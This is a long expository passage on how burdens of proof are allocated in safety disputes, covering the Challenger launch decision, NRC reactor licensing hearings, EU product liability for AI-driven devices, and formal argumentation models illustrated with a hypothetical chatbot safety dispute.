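$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4} = \frac{35}{8{,}855} = \frac{1}{253}.$$

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known, but the pattern would be hard to dismiss as luck.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the 23 flights to work out what NASA could have predicted. They used logistic regression, which here gives each of the six primary O-rings a probability of damage $p$ that depends on the temperature $T$:

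$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bT.$$

Fitting this equation to Simonoff's list gives $a = 5.085$ and $b = -0.1156$, so each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The expected number of damaged rings is 0.2 at 75°F, 0.8 at 60°F and 4.9 at 31°F, the temperature that the three statisticians used for *Challenger*. The estimate for 31°F is a long extrapolation, because no shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of that temperature. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one damaged ring to all six.

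Most damaged rings do no harm, because the gas must also get past the backup ring. In Jackson's summary of the 1989 paper, a backup ring has about an 8.4 per cent chance of failing if the primary has failed. For the whole shuttle, Dalal and his colleagues estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to around 2 per cent.

NASA did not usually make such estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet on the teleconference, Boisjoly was the one asked for a number.

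### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of statistics, blamed the engineers. In his book *Visual Explanations* he argued that their 13 charts left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing one graph of damage against temperature for all 24. But *Case study*, which is university teaching material, says the engineers showed NASA a graph that left out only the undamaged flights. If Tufte's count is right, they cannot have shown that graph, because they gave temperatures for only two flights.

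Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had tried to get the missing temperatures but did not have them. They also say that Tufte measured the wrong thing, because his graph adds up all kinds of O-ring damage, while the engineers feared blow-by, which had been far worse on the 53°F flight than on the 75°F one. Their other objection is that the graph puts air temperatures and O-ring temperatures on the same axis. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but if he is right about the missing temperatures, Tufte's main charge fails, since the engineers could not have plotted them. The objection about the axis matters less, because extracts from the inquiry's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986) use air temperature alone and give much the same pattern, with damage on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder one.

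The graph might not have been enough anyway. Mulloy accepted that O-rings suffered damage but argued that the joint would still hold, and a graph of damage does not show whether it would.

### What each rule would have decided

Even the full analysis of 1989 puts the chance of disaster at 31°F far below one half. An attacker who had to show that the flight would probably fail would therefore have lost, with perfect charts and all the temperatures. The outcome depended on what had to be proved at least as much as on who had to prove it:

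| What had to be shown | By whom | Likely decision that night |
|---|---|---|
| The joint will fail | Thiokol's engineers | Launch |
| The joint will more probably fail than hold | Thiokol's engineers | Launch |
| Cold makes a disaster more likely | Thiokol's engineers | Close, but probably wait |
| The joint will more probably hold than fail | NASA and Thiokol's managers | Launch |
| The joint is as safe as on earlier flights | NASA and Thiokol's managers | Wait |

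The third row is close because the bench test and the blackened grease supported the engineers' case, but the 75°F flight and the ground firings weakened it. Hardy seems to have accepted that standard, since Robison and colleagues quote him as saying that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. In the last row the defenders lose because they had never tested a complete joint near 26°F. Mulloy knew of no such test below 40°F.

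The choice depended little on exactly how bad an accident would be. By the 1989 estimates, waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, so it was the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay. The length of the delay was also in dispute. Early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, but Mulloy was thinking of April. Because the engineers asked for a minimum of 53°F, Mulloy could argue about a limit that would have ruled out many winter launches. McDonald testified that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F, but never why it would accept a launch below 40°F.

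### Vaughan's account

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan doubts that anyone suddenly reversed the burden of proof. In her account, NASA and Thiokol had spent years accepting O-ring damage through their normal procedures, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. On 27 January the managers followed the rules of their engineering culture, which called for numbers to support a recommendation, and the engineers' case was weak by that standard.

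Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol as saying the evening was very much like an ordinary flight readiness review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together." Thiokol's own record also counted against its engineers. After the cold flight of January 1985, its analysis for the next review had stated that low temperature made blow-by more likely, that blow-by could happen again, and that the condition was acceptable, so Mulloy could reasonably ask what had changed.

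The history collected by the Rogers Commission supports Vaughan's account of the accepted damage. The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. By March 1984 NASA was willing to fly with predicted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which under NASA's rules barred further flights until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know it existed.

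Vaughan's explanation is compatible with the testimony of Boisjoly and Lund. Years of safe returns had created a presumption that the joint would hold, and the engineers had to rebut it without the managers needing to announce a new burden. Her account also makes it doubtful that a rule placing the burden on the defender would have been enough by itself. The launch constraint was such a rule, but the manager who had to meet it also decided whether he had. Mulloy told the inquiry that the constraint was meant to keep flights within past experience. An independent judge applying that test on 27 January would have needed only the fact that no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F to rule against the launch, not proof from the engineers that the joint would fail.

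## Safety disputes in law: nuclear licences and defective products

The manager who imposed the shuttle's launch constraint could also waive it, but a company cannot license its own nuclear reactor. In the United States, it must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency whose technical staff review the application. People whose interests the decision may affect can ask for a hearing before a licensing board, an independent panel with legal and technical expertise. The company is the defender in the hearing, and the attacker is its opponent, which NRC lawyers call an intervenor. The intervenor is often a residents' group or a state government.

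The intervenor has the burden of production and the applicant has the burden of persuasion. The NRC makes this division explicit in section 2.1117 of its rules, on hearings about storing spent fuel. Whoever asks for a hearing must demonstrate the need for one, and the applicant bears the "ultimate burden of proof (risk of non-persuasion)". For reactor licences, the same division follows from two separate rules.

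### What the intervenor must show

Section 2.309(f)(1), in eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, lists what an intervenor's objection, called a contention, must contain. The intervenor must state a specific issue, explain the basis for it, and cite the supporting facts or expert opinions, with the documents they come from. The issue must fall within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding that the NRC must make. The intervenor must also show a genuine dispute with the applicant by identifying the parts of the application it thinks are wrong and giving reasons. A general complaint that reactors are dangerous fails almost all of these requirements.

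None of this requires proof that the reactor would fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to change the hearing rules, describes the purpose of this stage as finding the issues that deserve an "inquiry in depth". An intervenor can base a contention on something missing from the application. Thiokol's engineers could have used such a rule in 1986 by pointing out that nobody had tested a complete joint near the forecast temperature. NASA would then have had to show that the launch was safe.

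The intervenor usually has 60 days from the public notice to file. After that, the intervenor must base any new contention on new and materially different information and submit it promptly. Stopping a licence from taking effect during the dispute is much harder. According to the NRC, a person who asks for this must show either irreparable harm that is "imminent, certain, and great" or that they are virtually certain to succeed. An intervenor may therefore have enough evidence to obtain a hearing but far too little to delay the licence.

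### What the applicant must prove

Once the board admits a contention, section 2.325 of the NRC's rules puts the burden of proof on the applicant, unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. The usual standard is a preponderance of the evidence. The applicant has to prove that there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public, not that the reactor will never fail. In a 2009 decision about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commissioners left reasonable assurance to sound technical judgment and refused to equate it with 95 per cent confidence or any other percentage.

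An NRC board therefore applies an ordinary standard of proof to a demanding claim. It need only be slightly more convinced than not that the margin of safety is adequate. With no percentage to apply, the board still has a lot of freedom in deciding how much safety is enough. The claim to be proved mattered just as much in the *Challenger* dispute.

The intervenor's task gets harder after the NRC has licensed a reactor. Under a combined licence, the agency approves construction and operation together, on condition that the finished plant meets a list of acceptance criteria. Anyone who wants a hearing just before the plant starts up must present evidence that, if nobody answered it, would establish that the plant fails one of the criteria. The evidence must also show that operating the plant in that state would be contrary to reasonable assurance of adequate protection. An intervenor who cannot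 show this because the company's report is incomplete may instead explain how the missing part prevents it.

### The Seabrook concrete dispute

A dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire went through both stages. The plant's concrete had alkali-silica reaction, in which minerals in the stone react with the cement and form a gel that absorbs water, swells and cracks the concrete. NextEra, the plant's owner, paid for tests on large reinforced-concrete specimens at the University of Texas. In 2016 it asked the NRC to approve a method based on those tests for monitoring the plant's structures and judging whether they were still sound.

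C-10, a citizens' group from nearby Massachusetts, petitioned for a hearing in April 2017. That October the licensing board admitted parts of five of C-10's ten contentions and combined them into one. C-10 contended that the Texas data were not representative of how the reaction was progressing at Seabrook, so the monitoring, acceptance limits and inspection intervals based on them were inadequate. To have this contention admitted, C-10 had to identify the parts of NextEra's method that depended on the tests and give a supported reason to doubt that the tests represented Seabrook. It did not have to show that any wall at Seabrook was about to fail. NextEra appealed, and in 2018 the commissioners upheld the board's decision.

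At the hearing in September 2019, NextEra had to persuade the board that its tests were representative enough. It argued that the specimens resembled the plant's reinforced structures and had swollen more than the plant's own concrete. C-10's expert, the structural engineer Victor Saouma, disputed that the specimens could stand in for the real concrete. His objection resembles the complaint that benchmark prompts differ from the requests a chatbot receives in use. C-10 was challenging the evidence for the safety claim and had no failure to present.

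In August 2020 the board ruled for NextEra but added four licence conditions on monitoring the concrete. NextEra had met its burden only for a more cautious version of its method, so C-10's challenge improved the safety claim. If the burden of persuasion had been on C-10, the board could have dismissed the contention as unproven and left the method unchanged.

However, C-10 succeeded only after the NRC's staff had approved the method and renewed the plant's licence in March 2019, six months before the hearing. The staff can approve many changes to an existing licence before a hearing if they find no significant hazard. The applicant still has to prove its case, but it has permission in the meantime.

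### Does the admission rule exclude valid objections?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for less at the first stage until 1989, when it began requiring intervenors to supply supporting facts or expert opinions and to show a genuine dispute. According to a history on the NRC's website, the agency narrowed the rule to prevent "intervention abuses", after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had brought criticism of its hearings. Defenders of the rule say that boards had previously spent years on contentions based on little more than speculation.

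The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, challenged the rule in court. It objected that intervenors had to support their contentions before they could obtain documents from the applicant and before the NRC's staff had published its analysis. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld the rule. The court did not decide whether the NRC could lawfully apply the rule so strictly that nobody could raise a specific and material safety issue.

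The critics are right that the rule partly favours groups with money and preparation. An intervenor needs an expert with time to read an application that may run to thousands of pages. A group that describes a doubtful flaw well will fare better than one that describes a real flaw badly. The NRC replies that intervenors can study the public documents and should set out their case at the start. This is reasonable when the flaw is visible in those documents, but it does not help when the only sign of the flaw is in a file that the applicant has not disclosed.

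The best argument for the rule is that the safety review continues even if a contention is rejected. The staff still examine the application, and the company must still satisfy them. A strict filter would be more dangerous if the attacker's report were the only check. But intervenors are most useful when the staff have missed something, which is when the staff's review gives the least protection. A high rejection rate could mean either that the contentions were poor or that the filter was too strict, so somebody would have to check how many rejected contentions later proved correct.

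The NRC did count how often boards used one route for admitting intervenors. Until now a board could admit an intervenor that lacked standing, meaning one that could not show that the decision would affect its interests, if its participation seemed useful. The agency found only two cases since 2004. In one the intervenor had standing anyway, and in the other the commissioners overturned the board's decision. The NRC proposed abolishing this route because it was so rarely used, but for the same reason abolishing it would save very little time.

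### Faster hearings after 2026

Two political decisions led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its hearing rules. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to license reactors faster. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump called for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months. The NRC began in November 2025 by removing procedural rules that it considered redundant or inconsistent with statute (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). The main changes came in a rule published on 3 November 2026, which applies to hearings that the agency announces from 3 December.

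The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's new hearing rule does not raise the basic standard for admitting contentions, though intervenors must now name the legal requirement behind each one and say whether they allege an omission or an inadequacy. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the rule also does not change what applicants must show to get a licence.

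The timetable changed much more. Hearings used to start only after the staff had finished their technical review, but they will now start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention. The NRC expects most hearings to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest to take less than six months. Its general counsel, Matt Pociask, promised that the contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

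A faster hearing can make an intervenor's burden harder to meet, even if the burden itself stays the same. The intervenor may now have to argue its case before it has seen the staff's conclusions, and the staff no longer have to provide a hearing file. If the completed review reveals a new problem after the standard date for finishing the hearing, the intervenor must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. The applicant also has to defend its application earlier, which could help an intervenor who is ready, but the applicant wrote the application and has had much longer to prepare.

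The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made the first stage harder. One would have barred organisations from using representatives who were not lawyers, because the NRC believed they often misunderstood the procedure. The other would have required both sides to submit evidence on the merits before the board decided whether to admit a contention. The board was supposed to ignore that evidence until it had ruled, but it would have been hard to read an applicant's full rebuttal and then judge only whether a dispute existed.

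People who cannot support a contention have another way to give their views. Some applications require a hearing even if nobody objects, and the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) moved these hearings earlier. The change lets members of the public speak without the "encumbrances of seeking a contested hearing", the agency said, as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). But giving a view does not make someone a party, so the applicant has no burden to answer it.

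In September 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed a new rule on environmental reviews for February 2027, which could change the issues that intervenors may contest before boards. It also listed a rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts that checks applications. If the NRC relies on other reviewers to catch problems that its admission rule excludes from hearings, reducing their role makes a strict admission rule harder to justify.

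### Proving a defect after harm

Unlike an intervenor, a person injured by a product wants compensation, and the manufacturer usually did not need anyone's permission to sell the product. European Union law therefore puts the main burden of proof on the injured person. Under Article 10 of Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

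The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states have until the same date to write the new rules into national law. If a country is late, claimants there cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but there may be no national rule that they can interpret that way.

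Suppose that in 2027 a patient in an EU country buys an insulin pump that uses machine learning to choose each dose. One night it gives her a large dose, her blood sugar drops sharply, and she wakes up in hospital. She can prove the damage with her medical records, but the defect is harder to prove because the manufacturer has the dose logs, the test results and the model.

Article 9 is meant to deal with this. The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A record from her glucose monitor and a doctor's opinion might be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, rather than as unexplained logs. The manufacturer can request disclosure too, for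 example of her record of meals and injections, if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim.

Article 10 then gives her several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer may rebut:

| Situation | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer might reply |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the dose logs as ordered | The pump was defective | Other evidence shows that the pump was safe |
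| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent overdoses | The pump was defective | The breach did not make this pump unsafe |
| The pump delivered ten times the dose on its display, in normal use, and this caused the injury | The pump was defective | The patient had tampered with it |
| The patient has proved a defect, and an overdose is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury | She had also injected insulin by hand |
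| The logs are complete, but proving why the model chose the dose is excessively difficult | A defect, causation or both, if she shows that this is likely | The dose was right for the readings it had |

The last presumption matters most for AI. It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, list machine learning as a possible source of this complexity. They add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove. She still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The patient could do this with her glucose readings and evidence that other users of the same model had suffered similar overdoses.

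How much this helps the claimant depends on the country, because the directive leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law. In Germany a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that a defect is likely makes her task much easier. In Ireland the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, so the presumption will add almost nothing if a court takes "likely" to mean more probable than not.

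European courts had previously dealt with scientific uncertainty without such a presumption. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court allowed national judges to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing of the illness and the lack of any family history. It did not allow an automatic presumption whenever certain facts were present, because that would have relieved the claimant of the burden of proof. EU legislation now includes presumptions, but the claimant must still produce evidence first.

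The pump's manufacturer also has defences under Article 11, which it must prove. One is that the defect probably did not exist when it put the pump on the market. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. An AI company that keeps changing its product therefore cannot rely only on how the product behaved on the day of sale.

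The manufacturer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The standard is objective and depends on what the available knowledge could have revealed, rather than on what the manufacturer's own tests found. If the pump fails once in 100,000 nights, 520 clean test nights would not establish the defence, because a larger test or a better method might have found the failure.

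According to the same recitals, information is not itself a product, which might complicate a claim for an injury from a chatbot. If someone followed a chatbot's cleaning advice and inhaled poisonous gas, the company could argue that the harm came from information and not from defective software. The claimant would answer that the software generated the advice, and a court would have to settle that dispute before the presumptions became useful.

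### Permission and access to evidence

Reactor law and product law put a burden on the defender for different reasons. A reactor company wants permission to create a risk for people who live nearby, so it has to justify that risk first. If the manufacturer of a medical pump withholds evidence that a patient needs, the court presumes that the pump is defective.

The argument from access to evidence and the argument from permission lead to different results when the defender discloses everything. If the pump manufacturer hands over all its records and they are easy to understand, the patient has to prove her case in the ordinary way. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the parents in *Schaffer*. A reactor company that opens all its files still carries the burden of persuasion, because disclosure does not give it any more right to impose the risk. Similarly, an AI developer that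 publishes every test result has answered the first argument, but the second still applies.

The argument from permission loses force once a regulator has given approval. Intervenors, for example, face a harder test just before a new reactor starts up. The argument also requires a regulator with the power to refuse permission, and most software has no such regulator. The argument from access to evidence can be applied without a licensing system, but the EU's version applies only after somebody has been hurt. Compensation may be a reasonable remedy for one insulin overdose, but not for an accident that kills thousands of people or costs more than the company owns.

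Neither argument fully explains what should happen when the manufacturer has disclosed everything and nobody, including the manufacturer, can say why the model selected the dose. A better reason for helping the patient is that the manufacturer chose to sell a product whose failures it could not explain, and she had no say in that choice. This is close to the argument for making a reactor company prove its case, except that the patient has to make hers after she has been injured.

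## Carneades: a formal model of claims, objections and proof standards

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to define burdens of proof, like those in reactor hearings and product claims, precisely enough for a computer to work out who is winning at any point in an argument. People must still judge whether a witness is honest or a test is sound, and the model uses those judgments to calculate which claims survive.

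### Dung's framework

Much of this work starts from a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It needs only a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The dispute over the chatbot might contain three:

- $A$: The chatbot is safe, because it passed the company's tests.
- $B$: The chatbot is not safe, because a tester got a dangerous answer from it.
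- $C$: The tester's report is faulty, because the prompt already contained the dangerous details.

Argument $B$ attacks argument $A$, and argument $C$ attacks $B$. Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set $S$ if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of $S$. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to $S$. A cautious judge starts with the empty set and applies $F$ until nothing changes, which gives what Dung calls the grounded extension.

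Before the company submits $C$, this gives $F(\varnothing)=\{B\}$ and $F(\{B\})=\{B\}$. Nobody has answered the attack, so the safety claim is out. With $C$ included,

$$F(\varnothing)=\{C\}, \qquad F(\{C\})=\{A,C\}, \qquad F(\{A,C\})=\{A,C\}.$$

Nothing attacks $C$, so it goes in first. It removes the only attacker of $A$, and the safety claim is restored.

Suppose the tester replies that the transcript shows an innocent prompt, so $B$ and $C$ attack each other. The grounded extension is then empty. Dung also defines a less cautious kind of verdict, the preferred extension, and here there are two, $\{A,C\}$ and $\{B\}$. A board that gets the empty set knows the dispute is open, but it still has to decide whether the chatbot stays up. If a claim needs an accepted argument to succeed, the safety claim fails, which in effect puts the burden of persuasion on the company.

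Dung illustrates his theory with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that the second's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist one, which justifies his side's refusal. If the quarrel stops there, the first speaker wins however weak his evidence is, because the bare framework does not represent the strength of an argument. An argument based on a single screenshot can therefore defeat one based on a year of testing if nobody answers it.

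### Three kinds of premise

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, proposed a model that looks inside the arguments. They named it after an ancient Greek sceptic and also wrote a program that runs it. In Carneades, each argument has premises and counts for or against a conclusion. An argument affects the result only if all its premises hold, and whether a premise holds depends on its type:

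| Type of premise | When it holds | Who must bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Only if the evidence supports it | The party making the argument |
| Assumption | Until someone questions it, and then only if the evidence supports it | The party making the argument, once questioned |
| Exception | Unless the evidence establishes the exception | The party answering the argument |

If the other side concedes a point or the judge rules on it, the model treats that point as settled.

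Suppose the tester cites a toxicologist who says that the chatbot's instructions would work. Philosophers had already listed standard questions for testing an appeal to an expert, but they disagreed about what happens when someone asks one. One theory holds that the argument fails until its maker answers, and the other that the questioner must first bring some evidence. Gordon and colleagues apply each theory to different questions. The tester must prove the ordinary premises, which are that the toxicologist is an expert in the right field and that she did say this. Her credibility and the evidence behind her opinion are assumptions, which the tester must support only if the company asks about them. The exceptions are that she is unreliable or disagrees with other experts, and the company must produce evidence for either.

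They justify the exceptions by pointing out that it is easier to show one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that none ever occurred. Similarly, finding one exploit is easier than proving that a program has none. However, Carneades has no rule for choosing the type. Its designers call that choice a policy question, to be settled separately in each field.

### Proof standards, with and without numbers

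The 2007 model has three proof standards. The weakest, scintilla of evidence, requires at least one usable argument for the claim, meaning one whose premises all hold. The "best argument" standard requires a usable argument for the claim that has priority over every usable argument against it. The strictest, dialectical validity, requires at least one usable argument for the claim and none against it. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that any of these captures a legal standard.

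In 2009 Gordon and Walton replaced the ranking of arguments with weights between 0 and 1, which allowed them to define standards with legal names:

| Standard | What the claim needs |
|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The heaviest usable argument for it outweighs the heaviest against it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, and the heaviest argument for it weighs more than $\alpha$ and leads by more than $\beta$ |
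| Beyond reasonable doubt | All of the above, and the heaviest argument against it weighs less than $\gamma$ |

The definitions leave $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ open, so someone has to choose them for each use.

Suppose the company argues that the chatbot is safe because it gave no dangerous answers to a large set of questions about household chemicals, and the board gives this argument a weight of 0.6. The tester's transcript counts against the safety claim with a weight of 0.5. The claim meets the preponderance standard, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. If clear and convincing evidence requires a weight above 0.5 and a lead of more than 0.3, the claim fails that standard, because its lead is only 0.1. The tester hasn't proved that the chatbot is unsafe either, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. If the company has to prove safety, the chatbot stays online under the preponderance standard but is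 taken down under the clear and convincing standard.

Prakken and Sartor get a similar effect while keeping Dung's attacks, by letting the standard of proof decide which attacks succeed. On the balance of probabilities, a slightly stronger argument defeats its rival and is not defeated in return. Under a stricter standard that small advantage is not enough, so the two arguments defeat each other and a cautious judge accepts neither.

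### Who has to test the weaker tools?

The company might reply that weaker tools, such as an older chatbot or a search engine, give the same output. If so, its own chatbot adds little to the baseline, which is what a poisoner could do without it. If nobody has tried the weaker tools yet, the result depends on how the claim about them enters the tester's argument.

The board can treat "weaker tools give the same output" as an exception. The tester's argument then stands until the company produces evidence from a weaker tool. If the company does nothing, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.5, and the safety claim still fails the clear and convincing standard.

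If the board instead makes "weaker tools do *not* give the same output" an ordinary premise of the tester's argument, the tester has to supply evidence for it. Without that evidence, the premise does not hold and her argument no longer counts. The company's lead then rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the safety claim meets the clear and convincing standard, even though the board has not changed the strength it gives any argument. If the premise were an assumption, it would help the tester only until the company questioned it, which would take almost no effort.

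The reasoning about unreliable experts favours making it an exception. The company needs to find only one weaker tool that gives the same output, while the tester would have to show that none exists. But a tester who claims that the chatbot makes poisoning easier is asserting an increase in danger, and a transcript alone does not show one. A board could reasonably ask her to try a short list of named tools and leave the company to find any others. The parties may also dispute who should carry the burden. *Formalising Arguments about the Burden of Persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor, 2007) develops a logic for such disputes.

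Choosing an exception settles who must produce evidence, but the board must also decide who wins if the evidence is balanced. Suppose the company finds an older chatbot that gives a similar answer, and the tester replies that the older chatbot's answer leaves out an essential step. The board gives each argument a weight of 0.4. If the company must establish the exception by a preponderance of the evidence, it fails because the weights are equal, and the tester's transcript still counts.

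Gordon and colleagues model a different arrangement for self-defence in a murder trial. A witness says that the victim attacked the accused with a knife, which is enough to raise the issue. A prosecution witness then says that the accused had time to run away. At this stage self-defence stands unless the argument against it is stronger, so a tie favours the accused. In a civil case about the same killing, a tie would go against him. Under the criminal arrangement, the company's evidence about the older chatbot would be enough to remove the tester's argument, even though it only ties.

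### How the tactical burden moves

In these models, a party has the tactical burden, the pressure to answer, when it would probably lose if the dispute ended now. Thiokol's managers mistook this pressure for a duty to prove danger.

Prakken and Sartor follow the tactical burden through a murder case. Once the prosecution has proved a killing and an intention to kill, the burden is on the accused, because she will be convicted unless she answers. Her witness says that the victim threatened her with a knife, which moves the burden to the prosecution. The prosecution's witness says that the accused had time to run away, which moves the burden back to her. She then shows that this witness was a friend of the victim, and the prosecution has to answer again. Each reply adds an argument to a chain like the one about the chatbot. Throughout, the prosecution keeps the burden of persuading the court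 that there was no self-defence.

The tactical burden is heavier for one side than for the other. The prosecution has to defeat the argument for self-defence outright, while the accused only has to leave the matter in doubt. In a contract dispute, the same party can have the heavier burden on one issue and the lighter burden on another. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant accepted his offer, but the defendant must prove that she was insane when she accepted it. Prakken had to change the logic to allow this, because an earlier version gave one party the heavier burden on every issue.

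*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), like some other works, suggests that the burden of production also moves back and forth. Prakken and Sartor reply that this confuses it with the tactical burden, since a party that has produced enough evidence to raise an issue has met the burden of production permanently. Their argument is stronger. Once the tester has submitted a reproducible transcript, the company shouldn't be able to close the case merely because she has not answered its latest letter, though the board may still rule against her because of her silence when it weighs the evidence.

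Both parties have to guess how the judge will compare their arguments. If the tester doesn't know whether the company needs a lead of 0.05 or 0.3, she cannot tell whether to pay for another round of tests. A board can prevent this by publishing its standard before the dispute begins.

### The Bayesian objection

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford objected that argumentation theorists had borrowed the burden of proof from law too readily. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold of proof and a rule about who loses if it isn't met. People in an ordinary discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, and Bayes' rule is enough for that. Two engineers who raise their estimate of the chance of a failure from 10 to 20 per cent have learned something, although neither has met or failed to meet a burden.

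Hahn and Oaksford also doubted that burdens of proof explain why some arguments are bad. "Nobody has shown that the chatbot is dangerous, so it is safe" is an argument from ignorance, and one traditional complaint is that it wrongly shifts the burden to the critic. In their earlier Bayesian account, such an argument can be weak or strong, depending on how likely the search was to find the danger if it existed. This explanation is better because it distinguishes a strong attacker finding nothing from a weak attacker finding nothing, which a rule about who carries the burden does not.

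*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the wider use of burdens with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. One man wants a friend to invest in his property, and another man opposes it. The friend will invest only if he becomes convinced that it will be profitable, so the owner bears the risk of leaving him in doubt. The example shows that burdens of proof exist outside law, but it does not refute Hahn and Oaksford, because the friend, like a court, has to make a decision.

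The two sides also disagree about how well burdens work within law. Hahn and Oaksford cite Richard Gaskins, who thought advocates use the burden of proof to win by arguing, in effect, that they are right because nobody can prove them wrong. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen answered that a trial has to end in a decision despite uncertainty, and that the parties know in advance what standard they must meet. Allen's defence is sound only where somebody has set the standard beforehand, and nobody had done that for the *Challenger* teleconference.

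The two approaches are partly compatible for a release board, which must reach a decision. Prakken and Sartor point out that a probability with a numerical threshold creates a burden of persuasion, because the party that carries the burden must get the probability above the threshold by the end. The tactical burden also fits, since a party can check which side of the threshold the probability is on now. They think presumptions fit less easily, because some rest on fairness rather than likelihood. The EU's presumption against a manufacturer that withholds its dose logs may rest partly on fairness, since a judge could apply it even if he suspected that the company was merely disorganised.

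Carneades and a Bayesian analysis can give opposite answers when a dispute over one premise ends in a tie. Suppose the tester's argument has the ordinary premise that the chatbot's instructions would work, and the two toxicologists' arguments on this are equally strong. Under the preponderance standard the premise fails, so the argument no longer counts against the safety claim, which then meets the clear and convincing standard. A Bayesian would give the instructions a 50 per cent chance of working, and a board with a 1 per cent threshold for acting would withdraw the chatbot.

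Logicians knew of this problem before Carneades. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta held that an argument resting on an unresolved point is not fully defeated, so it should still be able to interfere with other arguments. Gordon and colleagues reply that the point is resolved in their model, because the party that had to prove it failed to do so. That is a fair account of a trial, but it is a dangerous way to handle a possible poisoning. The board can avoid the problem by accepting a scintilla of evidence for that premise, but the transcript then counts at full weight, because neither setting gives partial weight to a partly proved premise.

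### Where the weights come from

The board assigned the transcript a weight of 0.5, and the model has no method for deriving that number. With a weight below 0.3, the safety claim would have met the clear-and-convincing standard. With a weight of 0.6 or more, it would have failed even the preponderance standard. The weights are not probabilities, since 0.6 and 0.5 add up to more than 1.

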